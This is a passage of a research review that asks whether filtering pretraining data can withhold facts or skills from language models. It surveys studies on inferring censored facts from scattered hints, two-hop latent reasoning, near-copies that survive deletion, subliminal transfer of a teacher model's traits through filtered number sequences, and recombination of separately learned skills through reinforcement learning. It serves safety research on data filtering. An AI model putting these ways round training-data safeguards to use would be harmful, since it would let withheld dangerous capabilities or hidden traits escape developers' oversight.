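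*Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports wider damage. The researchers replaced all documents containing code-switching, which means changing language within a text, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. Compared with a control that allowed for the effect of the replacement documents, perplexity rose from 40.5 to 66.0, an increase in loss of about 0.49. Benchmark scores fell by about 5 points. The two experiments classified mixed documents differently, which may explain some of their disagreement over tasks other than translation.

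*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found that adding text that mixes the two languages made small English–Dutch models better at picking out the correct translation of a sentence.

Scale had the opposite effect in Briakou and colleagues' experiment from the one seen for medicine and viral proteins, where larger filtered models fell further behind their baselines. One possible reason is that their filter removed only the connection between two subjects, and a larger model can rebuild more of that connection when it knows both subjects well. Larger models might also have made better use of translated text that the filter missed. In either case, a filter that removes only the documents that connect two permitted subjects could become less effective as models grow.

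### Why facts are different

Grammar is probably among the easiest capabilities to recover. Almost every sentence in a corpus follows the same grammar, so nearly the whole corpus is related text. Grammatical rules also apply to cases the model has never seen. Once it has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, it only needs to know whether a new noun is singular or plural to choose the verb form. Each BLiMP item also requires at most one bit of information, since the model only has to choose between two sentences.

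Arbitrary facts such as dates and doses lack most of these advantages, so the share of ability that survived in the grammar studies is a poor predictor of how much would survive in a subject made up mostly of such facts.

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested facts, and their results appear to suggest the opposite. They used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", with about 32 possible answers on average, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. For each fact the baseline had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one of them if that name appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. In models trained on Wikipedia, the share of facts learned fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

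The net change is small because gains partly offset a larger loss. The baseline had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong, or 40%. But it got 158 facts right that the baseline had missed. The researchers attribute these gains to weaker competition among the answers. For example, with Warsaw largely gone from the training text, the model no longer confused it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital.

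The filtered model could still produce the other 60% of the facts the researchers had tried to remove. Some sentences must have escaped the filter, which matched names and known aliases and so would miss unusual spellings and pronouns. Many answers can also be guessed. A person with a Polish name was probably born in Poland, and a frequently mentioned city is a better guess for a capital than an obscure one. There are far fewer such clues to an exact dose or a laboratory measurement.

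Among the ten training sentences that the researchers found most influential for each answer, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Removing the surviving facts might therefore require deleting text that mentions only Poland or only Warsaw. Sindlinger and colleagues had spared the most common names because deleting every mention of them would have removed a large part of the corpus and changed what the model learned about everything else.

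## Inferring a withheld fact from scattered hints

A filter can delete every sentence that states a fact and still leave text that implies it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues raised this problem for developers who censor training data in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They asked whether a language model could infer a censored fact from hints in many separate documents, without writing out any reasoning. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out-of-context" means that the model reasons from facts it saw in training that are absent from the prompt, and "inductive" means that the conclusion rests on many observations.

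### An unnamed city

In their main example, the hidden fact is the name of a city. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements on each. The statements identified these five cities only by labels, such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and another place, usually a known city. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and the distances contained random errors of up to 200 kilometres.

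When the researchers then asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they assigned 57% probability to the one people eat in the hidden city.

Three exact distances are enough to fix a point on the globe, so the training data contained enough information to identify the hidden city. With distances to 500 cities, the random errors would largely cancel out, and a careful calculation could place the city to within about 10 kilometres. The models were far less precise. They mistook Ankara for Istanbul, about 350 kilometres away, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities, but they could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as close together. Treutlein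 and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias from pretraining towards well-known cities, which is why they chose famous ones for the experiment. An obscure technical fact would probably be hard to infer for the same reason.

The task is also easier than recovering a filtered subject because GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A filter that removed Paris as a subject would have removed that knowledge too. The hints also came in a set with nothing else mixed in, whereas hints in ordinary training text are scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but add that the greater variety of ordinary text might also help a model make the inference.

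### Coins and functions

In another task, each training document reported one flip of one of four coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in the training data for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half. Telling a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model has to combine evidence from many documents.

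When the researchers asked which of the two figures was right, every model favoured 80%. The models trained on 80% favoured it more strongly, and this difference let the researchers correctly identify the training figure for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had therefore learned the information, but a person who asked just one of them would have got the answer "80%" whichever figure it was trained on.

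In the functions task, the models were given pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, and had to work out the rule connecting them (here, divide by three and round down). GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. The researchers could only guess why. In a separate run the models could define *x* + 883, so large numbers were not the problem, although that function had also appeared in extra exercises such as adding two functions together.

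In a harder version, the functions had no names. The models did better than the baseline at choosing the two functions used to generate their training data from a list of five, but their accuracy was poor. A fact withheld from ordinary text may also lack a name that connects the hints.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. Even so, they thought in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety.

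Later studies found related abilities. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names of invented chatbots and descriptions of their habits, without any sample conversations. When shown typical replies, the model could correctly name at least one of the chatbots. A model can also draw a much broader conclusion than its training text supports. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century.

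These inferences can easily be wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and concluded that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. The models learn to associate facts that usually appear together, whether or not one causes the other. For example, if several people in the training text live in Lisbon, speak Portuguese and play chess, a model might conclude that another Lisbon resident speaks Portuguese, which is likely, and plays chess, which is a guess. Someone who asks a model for a withheld fact usually can't tell which kind of inference produced the answer.

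### When two separately learned facts combine

Many hidden conclusions can be worked out from only two facts. For example, to answer "Who married the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model needs to know who performed the song and whom that performer married. AI researchers call these two-hop questions. Models answer them much better when they can write out the intermediate step ("the performer is John Lennon") than when they have to answer at once.

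Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, because a model may have already read the answers to questions about real people. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on sets of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these sets, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks where the person's spouse was born, and its answer, to teach the models to combine the facts. The researchers then asked the same question about 243 other sets, whose facts had appeared only separately in training.

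The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Balesni and colleagues called this a complete failure. The later version reports an important exception, for cases where the model learned one of the facts in pretraining:

| How the model got the two facts | Two-hop answers without written steps |
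|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

In the last case, the researchers taught Llama 3 that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it could have answered at most about 65% of the questions by combining them. It answered roughly a third of that many. The food questions in the city task also required combining a new fact, about a label, with an old one, about French cooking.

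GPT-3.5 combined thousands of distances, but GPT-4o could not combine two facts. A likely reason is that training rewarded only the first inference. Treating City 50337 as Paris makes every distance easier to predict, but knowing where Russ's spouse was born doesn't help to predict that Russ is married to Hay or that Hay was born in Showing. If this is right, a model is most likely to infer a withheld fact when knowing it would help to predict the text that remains.

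### Facts that the model has used only singly

Longer training helps models combine facts only in some cases. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The models saw 95% of the facts both on their own and in two-hop combinations, and the other 5% only on their own. By the time the models had fitted the training data, they correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the first group. After about 50 times as many training steps, they answered nearly all of them correctly. On two-hop questions about the second group, they still scored zero after 2 million steps.

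Wang and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out why. A transformer passes text through its layers once, in order. The lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second, so a fact could serve as the second step only if the upper layers stored a copy of it. Nothing in training led the model to store that copy for a fact it had only needed on its own. The same models could learn to compare two such facts, for example to decide which of two people is older, because a comparison doesn't need the result of one lookup to start the other.

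In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the two steps separately. Their models eventually succeeded when the first fact was the only one they had seen singly, but always failed when it was the second. The researchers then passed text through the same layers twice, which let one stored copy of a fact serve both steps, and this model answered every kind of two-hop question they tested. The failure therefore seems to come from the design of current models rather than a lack of information, and a different design could remove it.

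Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same pattern with short biographies, written in ordinary English, of 100,000 invented people. Models that recalled 97% of the single facts scored about 1% on two-hop questions. For some of the people, the researchers then added text that combined two facts, in nine different formats. With the best format, the models answered 76% of new two-hop questions about those people but stayed at chance on questions about everyone else.

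Text that named the intermediate person did not help by itself. A sentence that gave the birthday of "Zinedine's closest friend" without naming the friend did help, presumably because it required the same lookup as the question. The largest of these models had 774 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues argue that size would not matter, because a larger model would still lack the combined examples, but they didn't test large models.

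For a developer choosing what to filter, these results suggest that one document discussing two related facts can be more useful to a model than two documents that give one fact each. This may be true even if the document never states the conclusion that follows from the two facts.

### How far the early failures still hold

Larger models have become much better at combining well-known facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. On two-hop questions like this one, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-hop questions right, but no model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

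The best Gemini and Claude scores came from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the model extra computation without letting it reason in words. Without those numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mode and had to work around it, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores.

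How often a model can combine two separate facts depends heavily on the kind of intermediate answer that links them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models could combine 80% of the fact pairs when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A country's name appears in many sentences about its capital, language and leaders, while a particular year has fewer strong associations.

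The ability also appears late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had only begun to beat random guessing on about the simplest possible two-hop question, even with the facts in the prompt. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. In Balesni and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B could combine facts given in the prompt. It is the same size as those models but was trained on about 15 times as much text.

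Large models can therefore combine famous facts without written steps, contrary to the early finding. Greenblatt's questions used atomic numbers, award winners and other facts that appear often in training text, so models may still be unable to combine facts that appear there rarely and only separately. The related text that a filter leaves in is likely to include both common and rare facts.

Even if models never learned to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, that would make a filter only slightly more effective, because most users can let a model write it out. Balesni and colleagues' models did well once they could do so. But the questions in all these tests indicate which facts to combine. Someone who asks where Russ's spouse was born has already told the model to identify the spouse and then find the birthplace, whereas a person looking for a withheld fact may not know which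 facts lead to it. None of these experiments measure whether a model can find the right pair among millions.

### Passages that survive deletion

Verbatim text is a more extreme case, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage by reasoning. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They looked for memorized 50-token passages, meaning those whose second half a model could produce exactly when given the first half. They found 151,598 such passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch.

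With only exact copies deleted, the new model could still complete up to about 40% of the passages. The strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a memorized passage, and the new model could still complete about 1% of the passages.

The researchers searched the original training data for text resembling a random sample of the surviving passages, and found near-copies of every one. For example, a software licence dated 2012 is not an exact copy of the same licence dated 2013, so deleting one leaves the other. In preparing to repeat the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many memorized passages were licences and other standard text. Under the strictest filter, the surviving passages were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having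 seen that exact sequence. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model creatively reconstructing a passage from unrelated text.

In these results, whether a document counts as leakage or adjacent content depends heavily on how the filter defines a match. The exact-copy rule permits the 2012 licence, so a model that completes the 2013 version seems to have rebuilt it from related material. If the five-token rule is used instead, the 2012 licence counts as leakage, and the filter's failure to remove such text explains most of the apparent 40% recovery.

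Fragments are harder to classify because half of a famous sentence may appear in one essay and half in another, so neither contains a copy of the whole. Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to reproduce a passage from training data deliberately built to have no long overlap with it. They conclude that matching strings of words is an inadequate test of whether a text was in the training data.

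The problem is probably worse for facts than for passages, because two sentences can state the same fact without sharing any words. Topic classifiers score text by meaning and can catch some of these paraphrases, but they also need a threshold. A study that reports how much a model recovered from adjacent content should also report how it defined the filter's target, since a looser definition will make the recovery look larger.

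### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In one case, a model picked up a preference from data in which no reader could find a hint of it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a "teacher" model that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the animal, but a "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found that the preference did not transfer when the two models had started training from different random parameters.

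*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for that condition. A teacher model's preference changes the numbers it writes in ways that depend on its internal structure. Only a student with nearly the same structure will learn the same preference from those numbers, and models with different starting points usually develop different structures.

Tang and colleagues found that starting the teacher and student from the same model matters a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. They compared students with control models trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than every control, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and training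 data order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median rise was 0.8 points. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can also pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Such answers may contain ordinary hints that a number sequence can't.

Part of the signal in the numbers is how often each one appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that kept only these frequencies. In one family of small models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but only 5% to 36% in another.

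Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain what a filtered model learns from human-written adjacent content, because that content doesn't come from a teacher model. Subliminal learning could matter when developers train a filtered model on text written by an unfiltered one, because a topic filter would find nothing to remove. But these experiments transferred a preference for one animal over others, which takes only a few bits to specify. A body of technical facts contains far more information, and a model would have to learn all of it from the same faint statistical patterns.

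## Combining skills learned separately

A filter that removes only the documents combining two permitted skills fails if the model can combine the skills by itself. Researchers have tested whether models can do this by teaching them the individual skills, withholding a combination from training, and checking whether the models could still produce it.

### Learning to "jump twice"

SCAN, an early test of this kind, consists of 20,910 commands in simple English, each paired with the sequence of actions it stands for. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained small recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, to turn the commands into actions.

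In one experiment, the training set contained "jump" only as a one-word command. It contained "walk", "run" and "look" both alone and in combinations, so a network could learn from "walk twice" and "run twice" what "twice" means. The researchers tested 180 versions of the networks on combined commands with "jump", and the best got 1.2% right.

The networks could handle new commands in general. When Lake and Baroni trained them on a random 80% of all commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy.

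They also ran the "jump" experiment with "turn left" instead, and the best network got 90% of the combined commands right. They attribute this to the action LTURN also occurring in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", which taught the network how to use it even though the combined "turn left" commands were withheld. A keyword filter can fail in the same way if other text describes a technique without its usual name.

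Adding a few combined commands with "jump" to the training set also made a large difference. With 8, the best network got 38% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88%. Those 32 are only 0.4% of the roughly 7,700 such commands that SCAN's grammar allows. But the researchers repeated the "jump" examples until they made up about 10% of training, a far larger share than leaked documents would normally have.

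Other researchers soon found that the result depended on the details of the test. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which reviews this early work, describes much better results when every word had appeared in some combinations during training, and when convolutional networks replaced recurrent ones. But the convolutional networks' errors followed no clear pattern, which suggests that the networks had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, so networks had to recover the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN didn't necessarily do well on the reversed version. According to *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022), methods developed for SCAN worked poorly on CFQ, a test based on real data, but pretraining helped.

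Pretraining also makes the "jump" test much less informative. Web text describes people jumping twice, jumping left and jumping around, so a language model pretrained on it has already been trained on these combinations, even if a small training set leaves those commands out. To test current models, researchers therefore have to invent new skills or use more combinations than anyone could have written down.

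### A small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, withheld combinations of properties from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The images had eight possible combinations of shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The models trained on large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property (large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles).

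The other four combinations were absent from the training images. Three of them, such as the large blue triangle, differ in one property from the closest combination the model had seen, while the small blue triangle differs in two. The model learned to draw those three after about 20 passes through the training data, and quite suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle after about 40.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. The model has to get shape, colour and size right at once, so one weak property spoils the image. In their simplified account, a model has a probability $p$ of learning each of $n$ abilities at any step, and the chance that it has learned all of them after $t$ steps is

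$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.05 and three abilities, the chance of having learned all three is 26% after 20 steps and 87% after 60. By this account, a filter that removes one ability entirely should prevent the combination. If the filter only slows the learning of that ability, a test early in training could make it look much more effective than it will be by the end.

The model's success depended on which combinations were in its training data. In another training set, the only small shapes were triangles. When the researchers asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle, because nothing in the training images separated size from shape. Further training on the large blue triangle did not correct this, and training on small circles overwrote other things the model had learned. Wiedemer and colleagues' condition of sufficient support is meant to exclude this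 kind of failure. The failure suggests that a filter can sometimes prevent recombination while leaving every part in the data, if one part always appears with the same other part.

Okawa and colleagues also varied how many images of a single combination the model saw. About 10 large blue circles, in a training set of about 5,000 images, were enough for it to learn to change colour, while the ability to change shape appeared only above a certain threshold. They suggest that a filter for harmful images doesn't have to be perfect as long as the number of leaked images stays below such a threshold. That is encouraging in principle, but 10 images is a very low threshold, and a developer wouldn't know the threshold for a given subject in advance. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying results from such simple images directly to large models. On photographs of faces, the model again mostly learned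 the nearer combinations first, but some did not reach full accuracy in the training time available.

### Combining named skills in a short text

Skill-Mix, by Yu and colleagues, tests whether a model can write a short text on a given topic that demonstrates several named skills, such as metaphor or a particular kind of logical argument. With 101 skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.9 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic, so a training corpus can't contain every combination, even though it will contain many of the skills separately.

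In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 could combine five or six skills reasonably well, while a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model struggled with three. They also cite Yu and colleagues' estimate that, excluding common skills, about 11% of random combinations of five skills and a topic would appear in 2 trillion tokens of text. GPT-4 succeeded on more than 11% of such combinations, so it had probably never read some of the ones it produced. The argument is weaker if GPT-4 trained on much more than 2 trillion tokens.

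Zhao and colleagues then tested whether smaller models could learn from examples to combine skills. They fine-tuned two models on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4. Some texts combined two or three skills, but only literary and rhetorical ones. The other 48 skills, which included logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's beliefs, appeared only one at a time. The fine-tuning texts therefore included no combinations of those 48 skills, and no combinations of four or more skills of any kind.

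The table shows how often the models got full marks on combinations of the 48 held-out skills.

| Model and fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, none | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, single skills only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, up to three skills together | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
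| Mistral 7B, single skills only | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, up to three skills together | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled LLaMA-2's score on single skills, to 87%, but barely changed its score on combinations of three, which was 5% after training. If the model's success on each skill were independent, it would combine three correctly about 66% of the time. The length limit accounts for some of that gap, since the model has to fit three skills into two sentences. But training on combinations of rhetorical skills raised the score for three logical or practical skills to 37%, so the models seem to have learned something general about combining skills.

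Success still fell quickly with each added skill. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the skills they tested are closely related. The models had presumably read about all 101 skills in pretraining, because each has a Wikipedia entry, and some of the "absent" combinations must have appeared there too. GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, but a second grader, Claude 3 Opus, gave higher scores with a similar pattern.

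*Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a stricter version with two logical skills. The researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter model each skill separately, as a new vocabulary item, and left out any text that used both. They report that the model could then use the two together. However, the training texts combined each skill with various others, so the model had seen each in more than one setting, unlike the diffusion model that had seen only small triangles.

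### Text that shows how and text that states what

These experiments start from skills the model already has. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which pretraining documents such skills come from. They ranked 5 million documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each document contributed to a model's answer. They did this for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

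The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers found documents containing steps of the solution for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked outside the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

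The influential documents for mathematics mostly showed a method. Documents that gave the procedure for finding a slope, in code or as a formula, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This was mostly not the case for factual questions. The models also depended less on any single document for mathematics than for facts.

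To remove a fact, a developer can look for text that states it, although for many factual questions no such document appeared near the top of the ranking for the models' answers. Removing a skill is different because the documents that teach it don't have to contain any of the problems a user will later ask about. A filter that deleted worked answers to dangerous questions could miss harmless examples that teach the same method.

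The slope results also limit that argument. A page that explains how to calculate a slope is about slopes, so a topic filter could find and remove it. Subtraction and division would remain, but Ruis and colleagues didn't test whether a model could combine them into the missing method. Documents that helped with slopes generally didn't help with other kinds of mathematics, which suggests that much of this knowledge is specific to one procedure. Computer code was an exception, since it was unusually influential for every kind of mathematical question. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) adds experimental evidence that particular kinds of data generated by simple algorithms improve particular reasoning skills. A topic filter couldn't detect such data because it has no subject matter.

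Ruis and colleagues ranked only 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think missing documents are unlikely to explain their results, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. Their scores may also understate the effect of related text, because the models they studied were trained on unfiltered text.

### Learning to combine by trial and error

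After pretraining, many developers train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, so reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills even if no document shows the combination.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can combine skills it learned separately. They used 25 functions that transform strings of letters, for example by removing vowels or repeating the string. They gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16", so that Llama 3.1 8B could know them only from the experiment. They first taught the model each function separately. They then trained it further on some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

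When the second stage used reinforcement learning on single functions, the model reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised its score to 64% on unseen pairs, about 30% on three functions and 15% on four. A model trained on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, without reinforcement learning, reached only 15% on pairs and never passed 2.6% on three functions. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, whereas the other method only imitates successes.

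Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Before it, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one function. Afterwards none did, and most remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

The ability to combine skills carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model has to reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing given numbers. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers, and 35% after reinforcement learning on combined string functions. The string training didn't help a model that hadn't learned those basics.

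Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model must have a task's basic skills before it can benefit from learning to combine skills on other tasks. If this holds for other subjects, general training in combining skills shouldn't restore a subject whose basics the filter removed. The Countdown result is imperfect evidence for this conclusion because Llama 3.1 already knew arithmetic from pretraining. The model may have failed completely partly because training only on strings had made it bad at the new task's format.

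In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less ability to combine skills. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model separately on the two mathematical skills in each pair, then tested it on problems that needed both. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and the combined problem asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model improved a lot on the separate skills, but in almost all cases the improvement didn't carry over to the combined problems.

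Yuan and colleagues think OMEGA's models failed to combine skills because their training never rewarded it. Their own model trained on single functions failed in the same way. OMEGA also tests a harder kind of combination, because Sun and colleagues chose problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that separately trained programming skills did combine, and attributes the difference to the fact that programs can be joined module by module. Both OMEGA and *RL Grokking Recipe* found almost no improvement on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

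*Select and Improve* (2026) reports another result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues'. Its models learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts only if they had already seen some solved two-part problems. Models that had the separate skills but hadn't seen such examples didn't improve.

The difficulty of the practice problems may explain the disagreement. Reinforcement learning needs occasional correct answers to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each problem. At a success rate of 5% per attempt, it would solve 56% of problems at least once, but at a rate of one in 10,000, it would solve only about one problem in 600. Their model practised on pairs, which it could already solve sometimes. The models in *Select and Improve* practised on longer problems, and without any examples of combining skills, they may almost never have been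 right.

### How much exposure is enough

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much a model has to see of a new setting before reinforcement learning can build on it. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems with different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The models saw one setting in problems with up to 20 operations and the other only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. The researchers varied the number of these two-operation problems.

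All the models then went through reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them in the rare setting. This training had little effect on problems in the rare setting if that setting had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. If it had made up 1%, the models learned to solve even its 20-operation problems. Simple examples of the rare setting were enough, because the models could apply the longer reasoning they had learned in the familiar setting.

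This suggests that a filter may fail if it removes only advanced material and leaves the basics of a subject in place. A filter that removes nearly everything has a better chance, since training directly on the rare setting couldn't make up for its absence from pretraining. But the experiment doesn't show whether the share of the text matters or the amount. In these models, 1% was about 100 million tokens. The leak in the earlier example was only 0.005% of a 20-trillion-token corpus, far below the share at which reinforcement learning failed here. Yet it came to a billion tokens, ten times the amount that was enough in this experiment.

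The threshold probably also depends on the model. These models were trained only on arithmetic stories, so a new setting meant unfamiliar words as well as unfamiliar problems. A model pretrained on ordinary text would already have learned words like "zoo".

### New skills or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates skills or only draws out ones the model already has. Evidence for the second view comes from tests that give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe 2025 work by Yang Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved scores on a single attempt, but the original model caught up when given many attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will solve a problem within 128 tries about 72% of the time. Training that makes it succeed on the first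 try is very useful but doesn't give the model a new ability.

Yuan and colleagues found this pattern on their easy problems and the opposite on hard ones. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with a thousand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue reconcile the two views by considering how hard the problems are. Their models gained nothing at 128 attempts on problems like those in pretraining, but did gain on longer problems if, after pretraining, they were trained on problems just beyond what they could reliably solve.

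*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* offers stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can build new skills, because its authors controlled all the pretraining data. They pretrained a model on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Afterward it solved held-out problems that the model before this training rarely solved, even with far more attempts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) attributes such gains to reusing parts the model already knew, and tests this on string-function combinations that appeared in neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning.

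However, a longer chain is not always a new combination. In *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora point out that researchers often confuse the two, and they separate them in Countdown by sorting solutions by the structure of the calculation. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, the starting model trains on all 441 ordered pairs of 21 string functions before it is tested on chains of four or five, so the test is of longer chains made from familiar pairs. Yuan and colleagues' results on unseen pairs are more relevant to a filter that withholds one particular pair.

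On either view, the model needs the component skills before reinforcement learning can combine them, but which view is right affects how to test a filtered model. If reinforcement learning only draws out existing skills, sampling many attempts before that training should reveal roughly what the model could do afterwards. If it can create new combinations, even a thousand failed attempts beforehand don't rule out the ability appearing later. The studies that filtered biology and medicine report no reinforcement learning of this kind, so their scores don't show what the models could do after it.

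## Models limited to old text, and models already released

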